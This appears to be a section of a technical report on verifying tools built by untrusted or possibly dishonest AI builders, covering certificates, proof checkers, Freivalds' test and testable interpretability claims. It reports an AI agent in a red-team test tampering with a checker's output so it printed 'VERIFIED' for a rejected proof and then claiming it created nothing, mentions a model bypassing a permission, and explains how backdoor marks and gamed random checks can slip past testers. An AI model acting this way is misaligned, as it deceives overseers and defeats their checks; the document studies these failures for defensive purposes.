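1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8)

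Both SAEs are exact, yet no latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the other. The activations alone therefore don't determine which directions are right.

A latent that recurs across seeds can still be misleading, because the SAEs are all trained on the same objective. Text about golden retrievers involves both the general feature "dog" and the specific feature "golden retriever". Training penalises active latents, so an SAE can reduce the penalty by letting its golden-retriever latent represent both features and keeping its dog latent silent. SAEs from many seeds could then all contain a dog latent that misses golden retrievers, and comparing them would make that latent look trustworthy.

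The tester can measure how strongly agreement between the two methods counts as evidence by running both where the answer is known. If they agree as often on a network with random weights as on the trained network, their agreement is poor evidence about the trained network. On planted features or compiled models, the tester can count the cases where both methods are wrong and compare that count with Fᵢ Fⱼ / T, the number expected if their errors were independent.

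### Making the second version more independent

Using a different family of models helps more than changing the programming language or the prompt. In the work by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three from mixed models obtained 0.44 of the possible gain, against 0.27 for groups from one model. Mixing languages raised the figure only from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts from 0.41 to 0.44. But versions from different systems can still fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues had 21 versions with at least one failure. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system. The gain also depends on which models are combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any two models Nogueira and colleagues tried, and groups of three drawn from them obtained 0.59 of the possible gain. A tester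 can measure how much candidate models' failures overlap on problems with known answers before choosing one to write the second version.

Clarifying the specification removes another source of common failures. The interceptor specification leaves open how to calculate an angle. One reading compares the interior angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees, and the other compares the angle on the outside with a threshold just above 180 degrees. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they differ in close cases because the program treats nearly equal numbers as equal. The study counted versions that used the second reading as wrong because its reference program used the first. One added sentence would settle this. For the circle mistake, the specification was clear enough, but the versions got the geometry wrong. A worked example with three points almost in a line would probably have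 prevented more of those failures than any rewording.

A human author is a sensible choice when both versions would otherwise come from similar models. However, Knight and Leveson's students also had geometry mistakes in common, and an AI system may have learned from the program the tester wants to compare it with. Regehr points out that the training data of coding models contain many C compilers, so Claude's compiler is not fully independent of GCC even though its agents had no internet access. Requiring a different algorithm may help more. For the circle problem, a program could try a fine grid of possible centres and check whether any is close enough to all three points. It would be too slow for a real interceptor, but it never calculates the circle that led to the other versions' errors.

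Comparing two versions on random inputs is as unlikely as other random tests to expose a dishonest builder's secret mark. If both versions run on every real input, an attacker who uses the mark will cause a disagreement, unless the second version responds to it too. For a proof checker, the safest rule is to accept a proof only if every version accepts it, and to investigate when one does not. This rule rejects more valid proofs than a majority vote would, and it can still fail, since several Lean kernels have accepted the same false proof. Two copies of one model are a particularly poor choice for building the two versions, because they might pick the same mark without communicating.

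Even when all the versions agree, the tester still has to trust the specification, the choice of inputs and the program that compares the outputs. The tester also has to trust anything the versions share, including the compiler, the machine and any common library, as the auto_LiRPA bug showed.

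## Requiring a certificate that a simple program can check

Two versions of a tool can agree on a wrong answer, as many of the interceptor programs did. Instead of comparing versions, the tester can require a certificate with each answer, which is extra output that lets a much simpler program confirm that answer. It then doesn't matter how complicated or badly written the tool is, because the tester accepts an answer only if its certificate passes.

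### Certifying algorithms

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it produces a certificate with every output. They knew of more than 100 such algorithms. One takes a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, and decides whether the points can be coloured red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program would answer only yes or no, but this one also gives the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no.

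Suppose the loop is A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is red, B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red. But a line joins E to A, which is also red. Starting with blue leads to the same conflict, so the graph has no two-colouring, however many other points it contains.

The checker only has to confirm that the loop closes, that it has an odd number of lines, and that every line in it belongs to the original graph. The user has to understand why an odd loop rules out a two-colouring, but not how the program found the loop.

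A short certificate can also show that no better answer exists. Suppose a program has to find as many lines in a graph as possible that share no endpoints, and it returns three. If it also lists three points that together touch every line in the graph, three is the maximum, because lines that share no endpoints must each touch a different point on the list.

Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, adopted this approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after ordinary testing had missed errors. Despite extensive testing, at least two of the library's major programs were wrong when they first released them.

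### Freivalds' test

Some answers need no certificate because a random test can check them cheaply. Much of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices. If a tool returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B, recomputing the product by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds published a faster check in 1977:

1. Once the tool has returned C, choose a random vector r of 0s and 1s.
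2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A.
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. Otherwise, repeat with a new r.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the tool returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
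| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A wrong product passes one round of this test with probability at most ½. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product supplied by a language model, explains why. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row i and column j. Fix every entry of r except the jth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make the ith entry of Dr zero, as passing requires. A wrong product therefore passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

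Each round takes about 3n² steps. With n = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion multiplications for the full product. But the test saves nothing when the tool multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) points out, because that calculation takes only about n² steps. Language models do many such calculations when they generate text one token at a time.

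The bound also requires that C not depend on r. A builder that knows r will be (1, 1) can return the rows (20, 21) and (43, 50). Two entries are wrong, but the product passes every time because 20 + 21 = 41, the correct sum for that row. The tester must therefore fix C first and then draw r from a source that the builder can't predict, which rules out a random number generator with a published seed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version that freezes the product before drawing the vectors and lets later steps read only the frozen copy, so that a system can't check one product and use another.

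### Checking a program by questioning it

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a general theory of checking programs that supply no certificate. The checker may run the program on other inputs. It must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may do either.

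One of their problems is to decide whether two graphs, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. If the program reports that they differ, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names in the chosen graph, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If the graphs really differ, a correct program answers yes whenever the checker chose G and no whenever it chose H. If they are the same, shuffled copies of G and H are indistinguishable, so the program's answer fails to match the coin toss half the time. After 20 rounds, a false report again has about one chance in a million of passing. This method resembles metamorphic testing, but it bounds the probability that a wrong answer passes, even for a program built to deceive the checker, as long as the coin tosses stay secret.

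Later work used similar randomness to correct wrong answers. If an addition program fails on only a few pairs of numbers, the user can replace x + y with (x + r) + (y − r) for a random r. If a dishonest builder's secret mark is one particular pair, the program almost never receives it. But a mark in x alone would still reach the program, which receives x when it computes x + r.

McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan let a checker be a complicated program and then assume it is correct. McConnell's group accepts only checkers simple enough for that assumption to be reasonable.

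### Proofs from SAT solvers

A SAT solver decides whether any choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. If one does, the choice itself is the certificate. If none does, the solver has to supply a proof. For example, no values of x and y satisfy all four of these clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a proof in the LRAT format, in which each new step names the clauses that justify it:

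5. x, by clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true, and clause 2 would then fail.
6. Contradiction, by clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

The checker follows these hints and never has to search. The older DRAT format omits them, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. For the biggest problem in *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), checking one solver's DRAT proof was projected to take more than 50 days. A different solver produced a proof with hints, and a formally verified checker confirmed it in 50 minutes, less time than the solver had needed to find it.

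Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write checkers for several kinds of certificate and prove them sound. No human reviewed the code or the proofs. The LRAT checker accepted all 206 proofs in a test collection, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. On the larger proofs it was as fast as lrat-trim, a leading unverified checker, and with eight threads it took 38 per cent of lrat-trim's time, so a formally verified checker need not be slow. Large proofs are still a problem because they take time to write and space to store. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) reduces their size by letting a solver prove a repeated pattern once, as a lemma, and reuse it.

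Certificates also work for the SMT solvers that program verifiers rely on. Verus, a verifier for Rust, accepts a program if the solver Z3 reports that certain formulas are unsatisfiable. The agents extended Z3 to write a certificate for most of these answers and used a separate chain of tools for the rest. Philipp certified all 3,726 of Z3's answers for 20 programs, three of which were the agents' own checkers. This took about 22 minutes, compared with 23 for the original verification, so certification roughly doubled the total time. However, Philipp designed the format around these programs, and it may cover less of other people's code.

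### Proof-carrying code

A certificate can also come with a program rather than an answer. In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, the recipient publishes a safety policy, and the builder supplies a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient checks the proof once, before running the program. For an interpretability tool, the policy might forbid changing the model's weights or writing outside the tool's own memory.

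Such a proof protects the recipient's machine and files, but it covers only what the policy states. The tool could satisfy the policy above and still attach the wrong label to every latent.

### Proofs from neural network verifiers

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) applies the idea to programs that contain neural networks. It argues that proving a mature neural network verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, so the verifier should produce proofs that a smaller program can check.

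Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, illustrate such proofs with a toy network whose output is y = f₂ + 2f₃. Both f₂ and f₃ come from ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. To prove that y is never −1 or less, the verifier supposes that it is and looks for a contradiction. A simple one comes from rearranging the equation:

y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0

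If y is at most −1 and the other two variables are at least 0, the left side is at most −1, so it can't equal 0.

In general, write the network's linear equations as AV = 0, where each variable Vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The certificate is a vector w that specifies how to combine the equations. The checker computes c = wᵀA and confirms that

Σ cᵢuᵢ (over positive cᵢ) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over negative cᵢ) < 0

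The left side is the largest value the combined equation can take. Since the equation requires the value 0, no input satisfies it. Finding w may be hard, but checking it with exact fractions takes time roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in A, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025).

A ReLU neuron is linear only while it stays on or stays off, so the verifier often has to consider the two cases separately. The full proof is then a tree of cases with a vector w at the end of every branch. Thirty neurons that all need splitting could produce a billion branches. Isac and colleagues deleted steps that the final proof did not use. On average, this made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller, cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent and lengthened verification by 7 to 20 per cent, depending on the benchmark.

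Floating-point arithmetic is one of the main reasons to want these proofs. Verifiers use it because it is fast, but it keeps only a limited number of digits, so a rounding error can make a verifier find a contradiction where none exists. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that the proof check then fails at that branch, and a slower, exact solver can retry it. This protection is weaker if the checker also rounds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the proof checker built into the verifier Marabou used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement with exact arithmetic and a formally verified core, which is more reliable but handles large proofs less well.

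Even an exact proof may not apply to the network people run, because that network rounds its results. For example, a network that computes (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 returns x in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 0 when x = 1, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. A proof in exact arithmetic that the output is at least 1 whenever x is at least 1 would be valid, but the running network would violate that claim. Proving claims about the floating-point code is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight program verifiers on 912 such problems. On average, they solved 11 per cent and gave wrong answers on about 3 per cent.

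The main competition for neural network verifiers does not yet require proofs. In 2026, vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, reported 1,161 claims in the main track as false and 1,947 as true. The competition required a counterexample for each claim reported as false, but no comparable evidence for those reported as true. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

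### Claims without a cheap certificate

Claims that nothing was missed often have very long certificates or none that anyone knows. McConnell and colleagues knew of no certificate for the claim that a given cut of a graph into two parts has the smallest total edge weight. Proofs from SAT solvers and neural network verifiers can establish that no solution exists, but they can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A certificate that a language model has no backdoor would have to cover every input, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

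Claims about natural inputs are also hard to certify, because no formula defines those inputs. Suppose a builder reports that an SAE latent fires on 95 per cent of texts about dogs. A checker can confirm the count on a fixed file of texts, but not that the file resembles what people will write next year. Even a proof about a model's accuracy needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, so for natural inputs the tester still has to rely on random samples and their statistical bounds.

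Other claims, such as the claim that a latent represents deception, have no agreed formal statement. Trying to write a checker is still useful, because whoever writes it must say exactly what would count as a right answer. When LEDA's developers did this, they found hidden assumptions in their own specifications. One program relied on every point in a graph having at least one line.

### The checker, the statement and the input

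When an answer passes the check, its certificate protects against all three kinds of builder. Carelessness and tuning can leave a tool unable to certify some answers, and a secret mark can make it give a wrong answer, but none of these can produce a valid proof of something false. A dishonest builder can still make the tool withhold certificates on chosen inputs, or choose which of several correct answers to give.

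The tester also has to trust the checker. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) observes that an error in a certifying program goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong output and the checker accepts it. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but a hostile builder can study the checker and write a certificate that exploits a bug in it. Philipp found such bugs in three widely used proof checkers. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10, written as 010, to be false, it finds a contradiction and wrongly accepts a proof that the formula has no solution.

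A proof of the checker's soundness may also leave out the code that reports the verdict. In a test of Philipp's system, an AI agent playing the attacker changed the functions that print the result. When the machine had a certain setting, the checker then printed "s VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. The altered program still passed formal verification because the soundness proof did not cover what those functions print. In its final report, the agent stated that it had created nothing. Philipp's system now rejects any change to the files that contain such code.

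Certificates greatly reduce how much people have to read, but they don't eliminate it. Philipp's agents wrote almost 132,000 lines of Isabelle proofs and Rust code, leaving about 5,100 lines of specifications for a human to review, half of which restate the other half in another language. The system also depends on several thousand lines of input-reading code that no human has reviewed.

A certificate may rest on unproved assumptions. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a search for certain number grids. Its proofs contain "trusted additions", clauses that the checker accepts without justification. If those clauses are wrong, further solutions could exist even though the proof passes the checker.

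Finally, a valid certificate may prove something about the wrong problem. Philipp gave the solver Sundance a script that temporarily assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. The remaining problem has a solution, x = 2. But Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x can't be both 1 and 2. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the problem Sundance had passed on. The checker should therefore read the original problem instead of relying on the tool's translation. McConnell and colleagues give a similar warning about sorting. A program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every list always produces a sorted result, so the checker needs to compare the result with its own copy of the original list, which the program can't alter.

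## Turning interpretability claims into files that others can test

A builder who claims that an attention head "copies the name" cannot attach a certificate, because the claim has no agreed formal statement. But the tester can require the builder to write down what the claim predicts in enough detail for someone uninvolved to run the experiment.

### What the file must hold

Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a builder reports that "these heads copy the name". No result could refute this claim because it doesn't specify which name the heads copy, on which inputs, or how much they matter. The table shows a testable version for an imaginary small language model.

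| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, and version of the code that runs them |
| Components | Heads 3 and 5 in layer 9, at the last token |
| Claimed computation | The heads copy the name that occurs only once |
| Inputs | 1,000 pairs of sentences from a given template and list of names. The paired sentences share no names, and the repeated name comes first in half of all sentences |
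| Intervention | Run the first sentence of each pair, but replace the two heads' outputs with their outputs on the second |
| Predicted effect | The average effect e, defined below, is at least 0.5 |
| Tolerance | The whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the average must lie above 0.5 |
| Script | Code that draws the pairs from a seed, runs the experiment and prints "pass" or "fail" |

Let s be the model's raw score for the second sentence's answer minus its score for the first sentence's answer. The effect is

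e = (s after the replacement − s on the first sentence) / (s on the second sentence − s on the first sentence)

If the second sentence is "When Tom and Alice went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", s is the score for "Alice" minus the score for "Mary". If s is −4 on the first sentence, 4 on the second, and 1 after the replacement, then e = 5/8 = 0.625. If the average over all pairs is 0.58, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.60, the claim passes. If the average is 0.47, the claim fails, and the builder can't answer that the heads copy the name "to some extent", because the file set the threshold before the test.

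Heads that copied whichever name came first would raise the score of "Tom" here, not "Alice". If the answer always came first, that rival explanation would predict the same result as the builder's, so the test could not distinguish between them.

The tester should supply the seed after the builder has frozen the file, and repeat the test on randomly chosen pairs of heads. If the random pairs have as large an effect, the effect is not specific to heads 3 and 5. It is also safer to write a new script from the other fields than to run the builder's, because a script can print "pass" for the wrong reason. The validation code in the MechEvalAgent study, for example, only checked whether an item was in a list.

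### Predicting the effect of an edit

Some claims concern only what a model does, so testing them requires no access to its activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, present CHIVE, a system developed with Anthropic that produces and tests such claims in bulk:

1. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
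2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows it.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. Each time, the model gives 30 new responses, and another AI answers the same question about each.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weak investigations.

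In one investigation, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds min to a random whole number between 0 and max − 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, usually stopping near 10. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently based the range on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

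Each claim gives the behaviour, its original rate, the edit, and a prediction that the rate will change by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by 15 or less, and excluded claims in between. The gap is sensible because a rate near 50 per cent measured on 30 responses has a standard error of about 9 points. The researchers also had an agent redo each edit from its written description, roughly as a stranger with a claim file would, and dropped the claims that did not reproduce, about a tenth of them. After further filters, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

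Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools: an SAE; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words. A predictor read the original conversation and one claim, could call a tool up to five times, and then gave the probability that the claim was true. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

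| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning each tool's prompts and settings.

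The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link in 3. Sometimes the output misled the predictor. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because the name was the default value in an unrelated tool's description. The NLA's text at that point was about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

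Similar tools had helped find some of the planted behaviours in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the traces left by narrow fine-tuning are easy to notice because they involve concepts that don't appear in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

The result has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and all had causes that a prompt edit could isolate. Developers mostly use these tools when no such edit is possible, for example to judge whether a model secretly suspected a test. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. If a developer reports that a model "viewed" its bypass of a permission as legitimate, readers will draw the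 untested inference that the model would not have bypassed a permission it considered binding.

The study also shows why a tool's report should include what someone could have concluded without the tool. Researchers had used an NLA to find the causes of four behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviours to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

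### Replacing a variable inside the model

A correct prediction about a prompt does not identify the components responsible. For that, the tester can use interchange interventions, the same exchange of values between a base and a source input that Gupta and colleagues used to train InterpBench's models. Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by computing x + y in a certain component and then adding z. The test has four steps:

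1. Run the claimed algorithm on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record x + y = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input (1, 2, 3), but set x + y to 9. The predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base input, replacing the component's activation with its activation on the source.
4. Compare the network's output with the prediction.

An output of 12 supports the claim. If the component held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it had no influence, the output would stay at 6. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the prediction is right. A low score refutes the claim about this component, but the network may still compute x + y somewhere else. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to choose which matches to test and can miss the real structure by choosing badly.

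A high score can also mislead. Networks often spread a variable over many activations, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, that gathers the variable into a few coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights were matched with 100 per cent accuracy to an algorithm that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Those models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm's structure.

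The claim file should specify the kind of map, such as a rotation, and the tester should repeat the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network. Allowing only linear maps avoids trivial matches but could make the test reject a true claim about a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

### Causal scrubbing

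An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right. In its running example, a model receives three numbers. Component A supposedly checks whether the first is greater than 3, B checks the second in the same way, and D reports whether either check succeeded. Nothing else is supposed to matter. The procedure is as follows:

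1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backwards from the output. For each component in the explanation, pick another random input on which its claimed variable has the same value, and use the activation from that input. A's activation could come from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
3. For components that supposedly don't matter, use activations from any random input.
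4. Compute the output from this patchwork, measure the loss, and average over many repetitions.

If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change. Researchers often report the share of performance recovered:

(loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss)

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial versions of their explanation recovered 88 and 84 per cent, and the full version, which allowed more replacements, recovered 72. They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase it has seen before. That account recovered only 35 per cent, but the figure rose to 86 after they added several paths it had left out.

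These percentages are hard to interpret. The scrubbed parentheses model that recovered 72 per cent had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 it would have had by always giving the same probability. A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted not really knowing what such numbers meant. A claim file should therefore give the raw loss and the loss of a trivial model beside any percentage.

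A wrong explanation can even score 100 per cent. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) constructed examples for *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. In one, a program adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false explanation is that the last number doesn't matter, which allows the test to replace it at random. In half the cases the replacement has the same value and the error stays at 2. In a quarter it lowers the total by 2 and the error falls to 0, and in the other quarter it raises the total by 2 and the error becomes 4. The average is

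½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

which is exactly the original error. Comparing the outputs before and after scrubbing, one input at a time, would expose the mistake, because half of them change by 2. In the discussion of the post, however, one of the method's developers objected that this comparison also penalises an explanation for leaving out random noise that has no bearing on why the model performs well.

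Vague explanations also pass too easily. A claim that the entire model matters, without saying how, permits no replacements and so scores 100 per cent. The claim that a component sorts a list is compatible with any sorting algorithm. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. Leaving a component out of the explanation can even raise the score. Some components stop the model from overusing a rule of thumb, and scrubbing them improves performance on data where the rule always works.

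Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever it would change the score most. Another option is to use the most damaging permitted replacements instead of random ones. Both are better than the average for testing an untrusted builder's work, because the builder no longer benefits from errors that cancel out.

### Proofs that use an explanation

All the tests so far sample inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over every input. The paper studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them can prove its exact accuracy, which averages 0.9992. This requires no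 understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

Each model's single attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. Since the head outputs a weighted average, the researchers could prove that a model is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. This leaves far fewer cases to check. A shorter proof groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst about them, because the head should give them little weight.

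| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Small numbers grouped, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The averaging trick in the last row shows how understanding tightens a bound. Suppose one part of a model contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−10) = −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. If the researcher knows that the second part depends almost entirely on y, the proof can combine the two contributions before taking the worst case.

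A wrong explanation can't produce a false bound, which is the most useful property for someone who distrusts the builder. Each proof method comes with a theorem that its calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. A skeptic has to check that theorem once and then run the calculation on the weights. If the explanation is poor, the bound is low but still true. Among the methods that approximate the attention scores with a single pattern, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the pattern more closely. A tight bound is evidence of understanding when the explanation also makes the proof short. Tightness alone is not enough, because trying every input gives the tightest bound of all. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for interpretability, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess both accuracy and simplicity.

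The main obstacle is error with no known structure. An explanation leaves out many small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. If a hundred independent effects are each either +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but the proof must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix behind the attention scores with a simple approximation, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee on accuracy became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. Larger models have more layers in which errors could combine, so this obstacle may persist.

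### Circuits with provable guarantees

A proof can also address whether a circuit behaves like the full model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z

where G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values, and δ is the tolerance. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then ask the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the outputs stay close. Starting from the full network, their program removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

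They compared this with the usual method, which checks sampled inputs, on four small image-recognition tasks. Depending on the task, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on the CIFAR-10 images. But finding one took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second with sampling. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

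A builder who claims to have found a minimal circuit needs to define "minimal". Suppose three components compute a, b and b, and the circuit combines them with exclusive or, so the two copies of b cancel and the output is a. Removing any single component changes the output, so a program that tries one removal at a time will find nothing to remove, even though removing both copies of b would leave the output unchanged.

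Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reach larger models, including GPT-2 Small, by proving something different. Their guarantee is that the circuit would stay the same if someone changed a few of the examples used to find it. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit finder on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component is in the circuit if the finder includes it with probability above τ, and out if the finder excludes it with probability above τ. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, every decision then holds after up to

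r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions. With τ and p both at 0.9, r is 4. The method scales because it never analyses the network itself. For the same reason, it certifies stability and not correctness, and a finder that always returned the same wrong circuit would get a perfect certificate. The certified circuits did do well in separate tests, though. On language tasks, they used up to 80 per cent fewer connections at equal or better accuracy.

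### Standards for exploratory work

Some researchers think tests like these demand too much of early work. When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, one commenter worried that it "sets the bar too high" for calling something a circuit. One of the method's developers later answered that an explanation in the method's format implies that the replacements it permits won't harm the model's performance. If they do, the explanation is at least partly wrong, although it remains unclear how wrong it is when the score is middling.

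In a later review, one of the original researchers wrote that the poor scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The same researcher wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and thought few others had adopted the method because it was tedious to implement and made explanations look bad. The review recommended judging techniques by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on small models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic had held up well.

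The objection is stronger against using a strict test to decide what deserves further study than against running the test at all. Redwood Research's work on induction heads was exploratory, and the score of 35 per cent led them to look for missing paths. A researcher at that stage can file a modest claim, such as that two heads account for at least a fifth of an effect. But someone who plans to approve a model because of an explanation needs to test it with a narrow tolerance and the worst permitted replacements, especially if the builder supplied the explanation.

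### From a predicted effect to an explanation

After a claim passes, the tester still has to trust the choice of inputs. Heads that copy names in one sentence template may do something else in ordinary text, and even Hadad and colleagues' proofs cover only small regions around chosen images. The metric can hide a failure too, as the average did in the example where errors cancelled. With a proof, the tester also has to trust the program that checks it, and SoundnessBench exposed bugs in verifiers including α,β-CROWN.

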